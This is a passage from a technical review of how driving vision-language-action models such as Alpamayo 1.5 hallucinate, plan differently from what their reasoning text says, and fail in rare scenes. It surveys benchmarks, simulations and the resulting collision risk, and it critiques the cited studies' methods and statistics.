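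The next experiment replaced the models' reasoning text with fixed sentences. A sentence that ordered an immediate full stop and gave the correct reason raised the share of Alpamayo 1.5's plans without a collision by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the object, but more than half of its plans still ended in a collision. For Alpamayo 2, no sentence changed the share by more than 2.6 points. Perfect reasoning would therefore not have prevented most of these collisions.

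A test on 300 unedited scenes supports the difference between Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2. Hiding the text from the action decoder moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.89 meters on average and Alpamayo 2's by 0.55 meters. Changing only the decoder's random noise moved both paths by almost 0.7 meters. Manalu and colleagues found almost no effect from deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text, but they had subtracted the effect of paraphrasing it, so the two results do not conflict.

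### Weaker reactions after later training

Versions of RecogDrive and SimWAM from several stages of training are public, so we can see when their reactions weakened. The table shows ΔP at τ = 2 seconds for NAVSIM scenes with a starting speed below 20 km/h. At higher starting speeds, ΔP was close to zero at every stage. The driving score is the standard NAVSIM score for routine scenes.

| Model and stage | Driving score | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
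|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecogDrive, language model trained on driving | 84.1 | +2.38 | +4.99 | +10.39 |
| RecogDrive, imitation of human paths | 86.5 | +0.85 | +1.36 | +4.88 |
| RecogDrive, reinforcement learning | 90.8 | +0.51 | +0.62 | +3.29 |
| SimWAM, imitation of human paths | 90.3 | +0.45 | +2.10 | +6.13 |
| SimWAM, reinforcement learning | 91.9 | +0.40 | +1.25 | +4.14 |

Each training stage improved the driving score and weakened the reaction to every object. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that optimizing for routine driving can make a model worse at handling hazards that are rare in its training data. RecogDrive's reactions weakened most between its first two stages, but those stages also use different components to produce the path, so training may not be the only cause. The reactions were weak from the start, and some of the later differences are less than one point.

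The weakness is not permanent, since a short round of training on edited scenes made RecogDrive brake much more often.

### Three questions about a missed obstacle

A text that names a hazard proves that the model detected it, but a text that leaves it out does not prove the opposite. Cercola and colleagues therefore looked inside Alpamayo 1.5. They divided the possible causes of an unsafe plan into three questions:

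- Does the network's internal representation of the images contain the hazard?
- Can the action decoder produce a path that brakes for it?
- Does the hazard change the plan enough?

The main test used pairs of CARLA scenes that were identical, including the ego history, except that one had a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 meters ahead in the car's lane. In 144 scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the sampled plans entered the space it occupied. At six new sites, the share was 65.0%.

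To test whether the network's stored visual states show that an obstacle is present, the researchers trained a simple classifier on them. It computes only a weighted sum of the values in those states, so it can do little processing of its own. It detected obstacles almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. Yet when the obstacle was 8 to 12 meters away, every scene had plans that entered it.

As the researchers acknowledge, this result shows that the information was present, but not that the decoder used it. Detecting an obstacle is also easier than recognizing that it is stationary. Similar classifiers that they later trained on reconstructions of real streets distinguished vehicles from an empty road more readily than stopped vehicles from moving ones. This fits ReactBench-AD's finding that the Alpamayo text rarely described an inserted car as stationary. In some scenes, the model may detect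 a vehicle but not that it has stopped, which would be partly a perception failure.

The decoder can brake, but it often brakes too little or too late. The best evidence that it can brake comes from the unsteered plans, since most of those made 8 meters from the obstacle already braked nearly to a stop. When the researchers steered the unchanged decoder with the obstacle's exact position, the share of plans entering the obstacle fell to 14.5%. This is weaker evidence because steering acts directly on the path, so it might force a stop that the decoder would never produce by itself.

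### The pull of the car's own speed

Cercola and colleagues compared how much the hazard and the car's own recent motion (the ego history) influenced Alpamayo 1.5's plans. They used 273 moments from real drives in which a stationary object was 8 to 45 meters ahead. The distance the model planned to cover correlated at 0.65 with the car's current speed and at 0.01 with the distance to the object. But most of the objects were vehicles parked at the curb, and none required braking, so a good driver would also have passed them at a speed unrelated to their distance.

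In a test that removed one input at a time, the ego history affected the planned forward position far more than the images did. The images had much more influence relative to the history on the planned sideways position, which makes sense because only the images show the shape of the road.

Removing the history exaggerates the problem somewhat. A planner without the car's speed has to estimate it, and an error of 5 meters per second puts the car 10 meters off after two seconds, so even an excellent planner would fail. The CARLA pairs are stronger evidence because they keep the history fixed and show directly that the obstacle changed the plan too little.

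The failure persisted in simulated drives where the model replanned repeatedly, even though a plan that entered an obstacle could be followed by one that braked harder and avoided a crash.

Similarly, Senna, a model that outputs driving decisions in words, chose to slow or stop in 12% of cases both with and without an obstacle, even though it often mentioned the stopped vehicle. Changing the speed in its input changed how often it braked. Counting paths that enter the obstacle can also be misleading. When the researchers gave another model, VaVAM, one repeated frame instead of a real video, none of its paths entered the obstacle, but only because they had become too short to reach it.

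### Removing the object that the text names

Removing an object tests whether a model's text depends on what is in the images. If the model writes "stop for the pedestrian" without using the images, it should still write this after the pedestrian is removed.

Manalu and colleagues started with the object that each model gave as the reason for its maneuver. Software located this object and traced its outline through every frame and camera view, and people corrected the outlines. An image-editing model then erased the object along with its shadow and reflections. In a trial of three editors, five people rated the one the researchers chose 4.61 out of 5 on average for realism and clean removal. The researchers discarded edits that left visible traces, such as the glow of an erased car's taillights.

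The removal experiment used edited scenes for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. When the models ran again on these scenes, none of the new texts cited the removed object as present or relevant. This is good evidence that the models do not constantly invent the objects in their explanations.

However, the test provides little evidence of how often models invent objects. Only objects that are in the images can be erased, so the method excludes every case in which the model named something that was not there, and a model that hallucinated in a quarter of its texts could still pass.

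The new paths did not always match the new texts. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of its lane. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The researchers found such cases by inspecting the outputs and do not report how often they occur. Small nudges are also hard to judge from the path alone where the road bends.

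### Pedestrians who make no difference

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed pedestrians from images regardless of the text and measured only how the path changed. They tested Alpamayo 1.5, AutoVLA, SimLingo and three planners without a language model. An object detector recognized the pedestrian in every original image but in only 8.5% of the edited ones, so most of the removals succeeded.

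The researchers counted a response as avoidance if the pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least 0.5 meters and increased its average distance from the pedestrian by at least as much. They used 246 scenes from Singapore. The car was stationary in most of the recordings, so they also ran each scene with a false speed of 4 or 8 meters per second. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a meter of the person's recorded path. Only 15 of these cases (1.9%) showed avoidance when the pedestrian was visible. At the real speeds, one case out of 53 showed avoidance.

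On a separate set of nuScenes images, Alpamayo 1.5's plans at 8 meters per second hit the pedestrian in 11.2% of cases, whether or not the pedestrian was visible. The planner DiffusionDrive had a lower rate, 7.6%, mainly because its plans covered only half the distance that human drivers did, so a low collision rate does not show that a model yields to people.

Darkening the images to look like night shifted every model's plans more than removing the pedestrian did. A larger shift is to be expected, because darkening changes the whole image while removing the pedestrian changes only a small part. But DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37% faster in the darkened images, although darkness is no reason to speed up.

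These results look much worse for Alpamayo 1.5 than those from ReactBench-AD, where it gained up to 36 points. Several differences could explain this. Yang and colleagues scored only the first 2.5 seconds of each plan, which misses any later braking. They also gave the model camera views that only roughly matched its normal camera setup and, in many cases, a false speed that contradicted the sequence of frames. The low avoidance rate is therefore weak evidence about how the model would behave with its normal input.

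### Hazards created by image editing

*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used an image-editing model to insert a wider range of hazards than pedestrians and cars into nuScenes scenes, including collapsed road surfaces, blocked lanes and conflicts at intersections. It contains 3,181 edited scenes covering 21 kinds of situation. People checked 168 of the scenes and accepted 163.

The human driver's original path may run straight through the new hazard, so it is no longer a standard for a good plan. The researchers instead marked a danger zone on the ground and checked whether the car's planned path entered it. The zone is the area a physical object blocks or, at an intersection, the area the car must keep out of.

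All seven planners entered the zone in most scenes. The rate was 78.9% for ImpromptuVLA, 81.9% for AutoVLA and 83.4% for OmniDrive. ST-P3, a 2022 planner without a language model, had the lowest rate, 78.1%, so the broad knowledge that language models are supposed to add gave no visible advantage here. ImpromptuVLA changed its path the most in response to the hazards, by an average of 2.2 meters, but was not the safest. Some paths moved in the wrong direction or not far enough.

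These rates are not directly comparable with ΔP from ReactBench-AD because they cover only the plans for the edited images and do not subtract the share of original plans that would have avoided the zone anyway. They also do not show how many hazards the car could still have avoided at its current speed. The differences between the planners are more informative than the absolute rates.

### How much one pair of plans can show

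Many planners start from random noise, so a path can also change by chance. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed one object at a time from 210 nuScenes scenes, making 3,062 edited images. They ranked the objects in each scene by how far removing each one moved Alpamayo 1's path.

Some of the averages make sense. Removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 meters on average, compared with 0.23 meters for a green one, although the software could identify the color of only 119 of the 531 lights. The rankings of objects by influence within a scene were much less stable. Only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank across three runs with different random seeds, and a tennis racket ranked as the most influential object in one scene.

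The researchers take the instability as a sign that the model rarely relies on a single object. Random variation between runs could also produce it, especially because they supplied a single still image from the front camera and blanked the others, which is far from the model's normal input. Either way, one edited image with one seed is poor evidence that a particular object caused a maneuver.

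## Error rates in ordinary and rare driving

Driving models often fail when researchers place an obstacle in front of the car, but such tests do not show how much higher the error rate is than in ordinary driving. Researchers can only measure the difference by testing the same model in both situations with the same metric. Few have done so, and most of them measured how well the car drove rather than how often the model's text was false or the car's path did not match the text.

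### Why ordinary recordings hide the errors

Most driving is uneventful, and so is most test data. In nuScenes, about 90% of the maneuvers are straight driving or regular turns, about 88% of the scenes take place in daylight, and the top speed is around 60 km/h, according to Wagner and colleagues.

Let r be the share of rare situations in a test, e_o the error rate in ordinary situations and e_r the error rate in rare ones. The overall error rate is

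e = (1 − r) · e_o + r · e_r

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of scenes are rare and that a model errs in 2% of the ordinary scenes and 30% of the rare ones. Its overall error rate is 2.28%. A second model with the same error rate in ordinary scenes that errs in 60% of the rare ones has an overall rate of 2.58%, a difference that random variation could easily hide. A model can also improve overall while getting worse at handling hazards. Theodoridis and colleagues found that RecogDrive's score on routine scenes rose with each training stage while its reactions to inserted obstacles weakened.

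Collecting more driving logs is of limited help. Cercola and colleagues point out that logs rarely contain a moving car that must brake for a stationary obstacle in its path, because human drivers usually avoid that situation.

### How KITScenes LongTail chose its scenes

Wagner and colleagues recorded for two years, starting in late 2023, and planned their routes to include many construction zones and intersections. They searched the recordings for road closures, accidents and bad weather. To decide what else was rare, they ranked the conditions and maneuvers in nuScenes by frequency and treated the most common ones, up to a cumulative share of 80%, as ordinary. Daylight alone exceeds that share, so night scenes counted as long-tail. Overtaking and changing lanes at more than 100 km/h also counted as long-tail.

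By this rule, a scene is rare if it is rare in nuScenes, so night driving counts as rare even though it is routine for most cars. The researchers also kept some ordinary driving at intersections to test whether models follow instructions. An average over the thousand scenes therefore mixes emergencies with situations many drivers meet every day.

On the dataset's ten-point planning score, three models that do not write out their reasoning scored 2.74 (Epona), 3.29 (UniAD) and 3.52 (DMAD). Three reasoning models scored higher, with 3.91 (OneVL), 4.69 (Alpamayo 1.5) and 5.06 (Alpamayo 2). A fourth reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored 3.13, lower than UniAD and DMAD.

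Most of the reasoning models planned better in these scenes than the models without reasoning, even though their text often didn't match their paths. High error rates in rare situations are therefore no evidence that reasoning models handle them worse than other models.

Writing the reasoning may not have caused the better plans, because the models also differ in size and training data, and hiding the text from the decoder hardly changed the Alpamayo models' scores. None of the models did well in absolute terms. Five of them had a median score of 3.5, which is the default for a smooth path that resembles none of the reference paths, and AutoVLA and Epona had a median of 2.5.

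### Parked cars and blocked lanes

Cercola and colleagues found the largest difference between ordinary and designed scenes. On 273 moments from real drives with a stationary object ahead, 2.5% of the paths sampled from Alpamayo 1.5 entered the space the object occupied, compared with 58.1% in the CARLA scenes with an obstacle in the lane.

The low failure rate in the real drives mostly reflects how little those scenes required of the model, so the 23-fold difference does not measure the effect of rarity. The objects in the real drives were mostly parked vehicles and none required braking, so a model that never braked could also have had a failure rate close to zero. In the designed scenes, the obstacle blocked the lane, so a model that did not react would hit it. The two sets also differ in their graphics and in the distance to the object.

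In ordinary clips, removing the ego history changed the planned speed roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. When Cercola and colleagues repeated the test on 120 clips that NVIDIA flags as rare events, including work zones, dense pedestrian traffic and unusual behavior by other vehicles, the ratio was about 12. The changes in planned speed were smaller in these clips, which the researchers attribute to lower driving speeds.

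The model therefore did not rely noticeably more on its cameras in unusual scenes, where the car's past motion is least likely to be a good guide. The test measured the inputs' influence on the plans, so it does not show how many of the plans were bad.

### Familiar routes with one change

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) directly tests how models handle unfamiliar situations, using 100 pairs of short CARLA routes that average 219 meters. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario of the kind the models were trained on. The other has the same road, starting points and traffic, but with one of 17 kinds of change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or an obstacle of an unfamiliar shape. The table shows the share of routes that each model drove successfully, averaged over three runs.

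| Model | Familiar routes | Altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| ORION | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The success rates of the seven trained models fell by an average of 15 percentage points, a relative drop of 22.8%. The rule-based expert, which receives exact information from the simulator and has rules for the new scenarios, had almost no drop in its success rate, so the altered routes could still be driven.

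SimLingo and ORION are the two models with a language component. SimLingo's failure rate rose from 20.7% of routes to 45.0%. ORION had the smallest relative drop in success of the trained models, but it had already failed on 48% of the familiar routes. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop, although it receives the true positions of all objects and so cannot hallucinate them. Unfamiliar situations can therefore disrupt planning even when perception is perfect, so a drop in success is not by itself evidence of hallucination.

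The size of the drop depended on what the change required the car to do. Gerstenecker and colleagues rated the four strongest models by the harmonic mean of their success rate and CARLA's driving score. This combined score fell by an average of 53.6% when the car needed an unfamiliar behavior, such as waiting at a completely blocked road, 33.6% when it had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, and 7.2% when it had to slow or stop for something that looked different. The models did best when the change was harmless, such as a construction site in another lane.

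Scene hallucination does appear in one unusual scenario, where a small group of pedestrians walks along the car's lane and the car should follow slowly or overtake safely. SimLingo's text often described a nonexistent car or cyclist to follow. Its combined score fell from 98.5 on the familiar routes to 19.7, and it hit someone in 87% of cases. SimLingo had evidently learned to follow vehicles and described the scene in those terms. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the language in its training data.

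In another scenario, a wall with a photograph of a road printed on it blocked the way. SimLingo planned a path along the printed road and described a vehicle in the photograph. Scores on the wall routes fell from nearly 100 to zero for all four models, including one with a laser sensor that could measure the distance to the wall.

Gerstenecker and colleagues do not report how often SimLingo's text contained a hallucination on either kind of route. The overall drop of 22.8% also depends on which changes they chose. The benchmark does not weight its scenarios by how often drivers meet them, although pedestrians walking in a lane are far more common on real roads than walls with pictures of roads.

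### Bad weather and what the sensors can show

Snow and fog are less common than clear weather in most places, and they reduce the information available to a model, so a good model should recognize what it can no longer detect. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with over 13,000 multiple-choice questions about real drives. The models received a camera image along with images made from radar and lidar (laser sensor) measurements. One set of questions is about whether an object is fully, partly or not at all observable with a given sensor.

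The table shows the accuracy of five models on these questions.

| Model | Normal | Rain | Sleet | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2% | 52.1% | 49.8% | 55.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 39.1% | 53.6% | 48.2% | 37.8% |
| Dolphins | 50.7% | 48.1% | 28.4% | 22.7% | 39.6% |
| RecogDrive | 33.8% | 37.6% | 35.0% | 37.3% | 35.7% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 13.9% | 7.3% | 11.7% | 11.8% | 11.7% |

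Yan and colleagues conclude that most models did best in normal weather, but their own figures do not support this. Of the ten existing models with usable results, only three did. Nine were less accurate in rain than in normal weather, but only four were less accurate in sleet. (An eleventh model, Perception-R1, has exactly the same five figures as Alpamayo 1.5, apparently by mistake, since they fit only Alpamayo's overall accuracy of 12.2%.)

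The mixed results may come from the questions. If sleet hides more objects, a model that tends to answer "not observable" will score higher without being better at judging visibility. Alpamayo 1.5 scored far below the 33% expected from guessing among the three levels, so it probably had trouble with the format or kept choosing the same wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped refine the labels, which may have given it an advantage.

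Most models chose a cautious action more than 90% of the time when asked what to do in poor visibility. Alpamayo 1.5 did so 99.6% of the time, but judged the safety of proposed paths correctly in only 42.5% of cases. Yan and colleagues interpret this pattern as caution without understanding what is dangerous. A habit of choosing the most cautious option would produce the same result.

Adding artificial weather to existing images allows a closer comparison because the road scene stays the same. When Mammen and colleagues added fog to nuScenes images, Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 47.4%, while the driving model DriveFusionQA's accuracy rose from 35.3% to 37.7%. Neither study supports a single figure for how much bad weather raises the error rate.

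### Hallucinations in common and unusual scenes

VLADriveBench comes closest to measuring hallucination in both common and unusual scenes, although Nguyen and colleagues did not design it to test rarity. Its scenes include a routine green light and the less usual case of a pedestrian standing in the car's lane. Alpamayo 1.5 hallucinated in 2% to 15% of its traces with the green light, depending on the distance, and in 17% to 19% with the pedestrian. ORION's rate was 7% to 22% with the green light and at least 50% with the pedestrian.

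Alpamayo 1.5 did not hallucinate when a stopped car blocked the lane, an exception to the pattern because this situation is also unusual. What was in the scene evidently mattered more than how rare it was, but there were too few scenarios to separate the two effects.

Larger collections of rare scenes don't include ordinary driving for comparison. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on DashBench, a set of 1,709 dashcam clips of collisions and other unusual events. GPT-5, which is no longer a current model, scored highest. It flagged 97.8% of the clips as unusual or dangerous but explained the event correctly in only 46.5%. When asked only to describe a clip, it captured the event in 31.2% of its answers. The researchers also found that models invented many road users and actions, particularly when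 the question assumed something unusual or dangerous was happening, but did not report a rate.

Every clip in DashBench contains an unusual event, so a model that flagged every clip would score 100% on detecting them. Suppose that in ordinary driving one clip in 1,000 contains an unusual event, and that a model flags it along with 5% of the other clips (both figures are invented). The model would raise about 50 false alarms for every real one, and its DashBench score would not show this.

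Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, give rarity a numerical definition. They score each element e of a scene, such as a traffic cone or a goose, by how few images contain it:

r(e) = log((N + α) / (nₑ + α))

N is the number of images, nₑ is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With natural logarithms and a negligible α, an element in one image out of 10 scores 2.3, and an element in one out of 10,000 scores 9.2. An image's score is the sum of its elements' scores, adjusted so that having many common objects does not make the image seem rare. People selected 1,000 images for the test from the rarest 1.25%.

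Models trained for driving noticed fewer of the important objects in these images than the general models they were built on. The larger version of RecogDrive scored 41.3 out of 100, compared with 55.2 for its base model, and the larger version of ImpromptuVLA scored 32.2, compared with 47.7. These errors are omissions, not invented objects. Mao and colleagues attribute the loss to forgetting during training. Without the same test on common scenes, it is unclear whether the models forgot rare objects in particular or now mention fewer objects in general.

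### From errors per hazard to errors per kilometer

Even a reliable error rate for a hazard would not tell us how often a car makes the error, because that also depends on how often the car meets the hazard. For each kind of situation i, let hᵢ be the number of encounters per kilometer, pᵢ the probability of an error in one encounter, and sᵢ the share of those errors that end in a crash. The expected number of crashes per kilometer is

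λ = Σ hᵢ · pᵢ · sᵢ

The numbers in this example are invented. A car meets a blocked lane once every 5,000 km, and its model plans badly in 20% of these encounters, which is one error every 25,000 km. If 10% of the errors end in a crash, there is one crash every 250,000 km.

The same model also hallucinates an obstacle in one of every 100,000 plans on clear roads. If it plans once per second at 50 km/h, it makes 72 plans per kilometer, so this happens about once every 1,400 km. If one in 1,000 of these errors leads to a crash, they cause one crash every 1.4 million km. Per kilometer driven, these errors are about 18 times as common as errors on blocked lanes, even though the error rate on blocked lanes is 20,000 times as high. Errors on blocked lanes still cause more than five times as many crashes.

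No published study appears to give all three quantities for any driving VLA. The 58.1% from CARLA cannot serve as pᵢ, because it is the share of sampled plans that failed at set distances, while a real car plans repeatedly as it approaches an obstacle. Suppose the car has five chances to plan and one good plan is enough to avoid the obstacle. If the plans fail independently, all five fail in 6.6% of encounters (0.581⁵). If the model always fails in the same scenes, all five fail in 58.1% of encounters.

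Benchmarks also do not provide the encounter rates hᵢ, because researchers choose how many hazards of each kind to include. No published study appears to have measured how often one driving VLA makes scene hallucinations or reasoning-to-action errors on matched sets of ordinary and rare real scenes, scored by the same judge. The ordinary intersection scenes in KITScenes LongTail could supply part of that comparison for coherence, but they are not matched to the unusual scenes in location or traffic.

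## How the errors lead to crashes and stalls

A false sentence or a bad plan does no harm until the car acts on it, and a driving model soon replaces each plan with a new one. Closed-loop simulations test whether an error persists despite this replanning. In the few simulations that researchers have run, Alpamayo 1.5 stalled on an empty road, drove into pedestrians when given false text, and hit stopped vehicles that it had room to avoid.

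### Stalls on an empty road

Nguyen and colleagues had Alpamayo 1.5 drive along a residential street in CARLA with no other traffic. The model wrote about speed bumps and animals that were not there, got stuck, and did not finish the route in any of the four trials. When the researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear, it finished every time.

The street and the model were the same in both sets of trials, so the text evidently affected the result. But the new sentence both removed the phantom obstacle and included an instruction to speed up. If the unfamiliar graphics alone were making the decoder stall, that instruction might have been enough to get the car moving. A neutral sentence about keeping the lane would have separated the two explanations, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report such a test on this route.

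Ego history, the record of the car's recent motion, may also help keep a stopped car from moving again. Once the car has stopped, this record shows it as stationary, and a model that tends to continue its recent motion will plan to stay where it is. A single hallucinated object could then keep the car stopped even after the model no longer mentions the object. This is an inference from other tests in which ego history had a strong influence, since nobody has varied the history during such a stall.

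The simulated test had no following traffic, so a stall only delayed the car. The test therefore could not measure the risk of stalling on a real road, where the driver behind may not expect a car to stop for no reason.

### False reports of a clear road

The opposite error, describing a blocked road as clear, is more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues placed a real obstacle on the simulated road and gave Alpamayo 1.5 the same sentence about a clear road at every step. When the model used the text it generated itself, it had stopped for the obstacle every time.

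| Obstacle | Crashes with the false text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the curb | 4 of 4 trials |
| Pedestrian in the center | 3 of 4 trials |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 trials |

The researchers attribute the pattern to visual salience, meaning how conspicuous an object is in the images. They say the text can override the weaker visual signal from a pedestrian at the edge of the road, but not the strong signal from a car that fills the lane.

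The samples are too small to establish this. If the true probability of a crash in a scene were 40%, four trials would still produce four crashes about 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴), so the result for the pedestrian near the curb is compatible with a crash probability anywhere from about 40% to 100%. The results for the two pedestrian positions differ by only one trial. The difference between the pedestrian in the center and the stopped car could also be chance, because a three-to-zero split in either direction would occur about 14% of the time if the obstacle made no difference. Only the difference between the pedestrian near the curb and the stopped car is harder to attribute to chance, because a split that large would occur about 3% of the time.

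Pedestrians and cars also differ in more than visibility. The training data probably contains far more stopped cars than people standing in traffic, so the model may have learned a firmer response to cars. A better test of salience would use one kind of object and vary its size, distance and contrast. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this, and they expect images to matter more with real footage.

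The false sentence also stayed in place for the whole approach. For the same crash to happen without researchers' interference, the model would have to keep writing that the road was clear as it drove toward a person. In the CARLA audit, Alpamayo 1.5 often left a pedestrian out of its text, but missing text changes its path much less than false text does.

These trials show that the text can help explain the car's behavior only if it affects the path, but then a false statement can cause a crash. In ORION, the text's meaning does not affect the path, so false statements do less harm, but the text does not explain what the car does. Nguyen and colleagues suggest either catching hallucinations before they reach the decoder or limiting how much the text can influence safety-related decisions.

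### Collisions with stopped vehicles

A car can also crash when the model writes nothing false but fails to act on a hazard it has detected. Cercola and colleagues tested this by having Alpamayo 1.5 drive through AlpaSim's reconstructions of real streets, replanning as it drove.

In one test, the researchers took a vehicle from the reconstruction and placed it, stationary, 40 meters ahead in the car's lane. They compared each run with a run through the unedited scene. Of 27 candidate scenes, 24 completed both runs. The share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five, an increase of 54.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 33.3 to 75.0). Of the 18 scenes the model had driven without a frontal collision, 13 ended in one with the vehicle added.

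At the points where the model should have reacted, the obstacle was 8 to 24 meters ahead, and gentle braking of only 0.35 to 1.4 meters per second squared would have been enough to stop. The simulation itself calls for some caution, though, because collisions occurred in a quarter of the unedited runs, and the model was already performing poorly in some of these scenes. Repeating the unedited runs produced no comparable increase, so random variation does not explain the difference.

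The second test avoided the problem of a vehicle standing where there had been none. It used 38 scenes in which a vehicle was already driving ahead of the car. In one run the lead vehicle continued as recorded, and in the other it stopped at a position it had passed through in the recording. The car never hit the lead vehicle when that vehicle kept moving, but did in 42.1% of the runs in which it stopped.

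Some of these scenes did not require braking, for example because the car's normal path would have missed the stopped vehicle. In the 24 scenes that did, the model slowed by about 2 meters per second compared with the run in which the lead vehicle kept moving, but still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 (54.2%, confidence interval 33.3% to 75.0%). When the researchers supplied the vehicle's exact position and used it to steer the decoder, the car stopped in time in all 24, so the collisions were avoidable.

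These results show that the model detected obstacles but did not brake enough for them. They do not show how many of the crashes were reasoning-to-action errors. A crash counts as one only if the model's text in that run called for a stop or a similar maneuver, and Cercola and colleagues do not report the text for each run. They write that the model often identifies the obstacle in its reasoning. In ReactBench-AD, however, the model's text usually did not describe an inserted stationary car as stationary. A model that writes "keep distance" and then drives into a stopped car may have misjudged the scene in addition to braking too little.

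VaVAM, a planner without language, collided in the same scenes and at the same rate as Alpamayo 1.5, so the failure is not unique to models that write their reasoning. VaVAM also left the drivable surface in most of its runs. Cercola and colleagues simulated all the hazards, and state that they did so to isolate the failure, not to estimate how often real cars would crash.

### Which perception errors cause the most collisions

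The tests of driving VLAs cover only a few kinds of error. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) compared more kinds in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* by feeding false information to a much simpler driving system. They use "hallucination" for any distortion of the perceived scene, including missed objects and delays. Their framework dates from October 2025, and they revised the results in November 2026.

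In their simulation, a car has to cross a one-way street on which five other vehicles have the right of way. A controller receives the vehicles' positions, predicts the gaps between them and adjusts the car's speed to reach the nearest usable gap. The controller has no VLM and produces no written reasoning. The researchers altered the positions before the controller received them in 9,661 runs and did not alter them in another 8,695. All runs included normal sensor noise.

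The study reports the effect on collisions as an odds ratio. If a collision has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and the odds ratio is the odds with the error divided by the odds without it. The regression implies that about 1.3% of the unaltered runs ended in a collision. When collisions are this rare, an odds ratio of 2 means roughly twice as many collisions.

| Error | What the controller received | Odds ratio |
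|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One real vehicle is absent | 5.20 |
| Blind region | All vehicles in a sector of 40 to 60 degrees are absent | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | Vehicle positions are rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 |
| Phantom | A nonexistent vehicle is present | 2.23 |
| Latency | Positions are about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds old | 1.81 |
| Linear drift | Distances to the intersection are wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 |

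Linear drift had no statistically significant effect. Missed vehicles caused the most collisions in this simulation, probably because they make an occupied gap look free, whereas a phantom makes a free gap look occupied, so the car may just wait or choose another gap. When GPT-4o listed what was in traffic scenes, it omitted objects far more often than it invented them. Counting only the objects a VLM invents would therefore leave out the more common error, which also caused more collisions in the simulation.

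The ranking depends heavily on the layout. Rotating the positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, while rotating them to the left had no measurable effect. When the missed or phantom vehicle was third in line, there were fewer collisions than without any error. The car could also wait forever at the intersection. Phantom vehicles would be expected to cause such stalls, but the analysis covers only collisions and distances between vehicles.

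Nascimento and colleagues also report that the errors reduced the car's average minimum distance from other vehicles from 8.62 to 7.02 meters, but the errors alone are unlikely to explain this. In half of the test conditions, the software decided once at the start of each run whether to introduce an error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. Only about 18% of those runs would have contained an error, yet the average distance across all of them fell by 1.73 meters. If the other 82% were unaffected, the distance in the runs with errors would have had to fall by about 9.5 meters, more than the original 8.62. Some other difference between these runs and the ones they were compared with must have contributed.

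The collision results look more trustworthy. Collisions did not increase significantly when the probability of an error was only 1% or 5%, as one would expect if the errors, rather than some other difference, caused the collisions.

The odds ratios do not apply directly to a driving VLA. The simple controller must treat the positions it receives as correct, whereas the action decoder of an Alpamayo model receives the images as well as the text. A false sentence in the text should therefore usually affect the decoder less than a false entry in the position list affects the controller.

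### Planning again several times a second

A driving model can replace a bad plan before the car has followed much of it. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter model designed to run in a car. The model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera input into a trajectory, so it can produce five or six plans per second if it starts each one when the last is finished. At 50 km/h, the car moves less than 3 meters between plans. The model writes reasoning only when needed, so in routine driving many plans would have no reasoning text that could be wrong.

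How much the frequent planning helps depends on whether the errors persist. Let q be the probability that the plan after a bad plan is also bad. The average number of bad plans in a row is then

1 / (1 − q)

If the probability q that a bad plan is followed by another is 0.5, bad plans come in runs of two on average, which last a third of a second at six plans per second. If q is 0.95, the average run is 20 plans and lasts 3.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 46 meters. Both values are invented, and no study appears to have measured q for a driving vision-language-action model.

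An error caused by the scene is likely to recur in the next plan because the next images show nearly the same scene, whereas a random error, such as an unlucky choice of words, often disappears. Ego history, the record of the car's recent motion, can also help the error persist, because it still shows steady driving after the car has failed to brake.

Late corrections also require harder braking. A car at 50 km/h that is 40 meters from an obstacle can stop with a deceleration of 2.4 meters per second squared. If it starts braking one second later, it needs 3.7, and after two seconds it needs 7.9, close to the limit on a dry road. A model that correctly decides to brake may therefore still crash because it decided too late.

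The simulation by Nascimento and colleagues supports the view that an error's persistence matters. In one set of runs, the software made a new random draw about every 14.5 milliseconds to determine whether to introduce an error. In the other, it made a single draw, and any error lasted until the end of the run. The probability of an error was the same in both sets, so errors were present for the same share of the time on average. The brief errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.34 and the lasting ones by 3.86, which works out to about twice as many additional collisions from the lasting errors.

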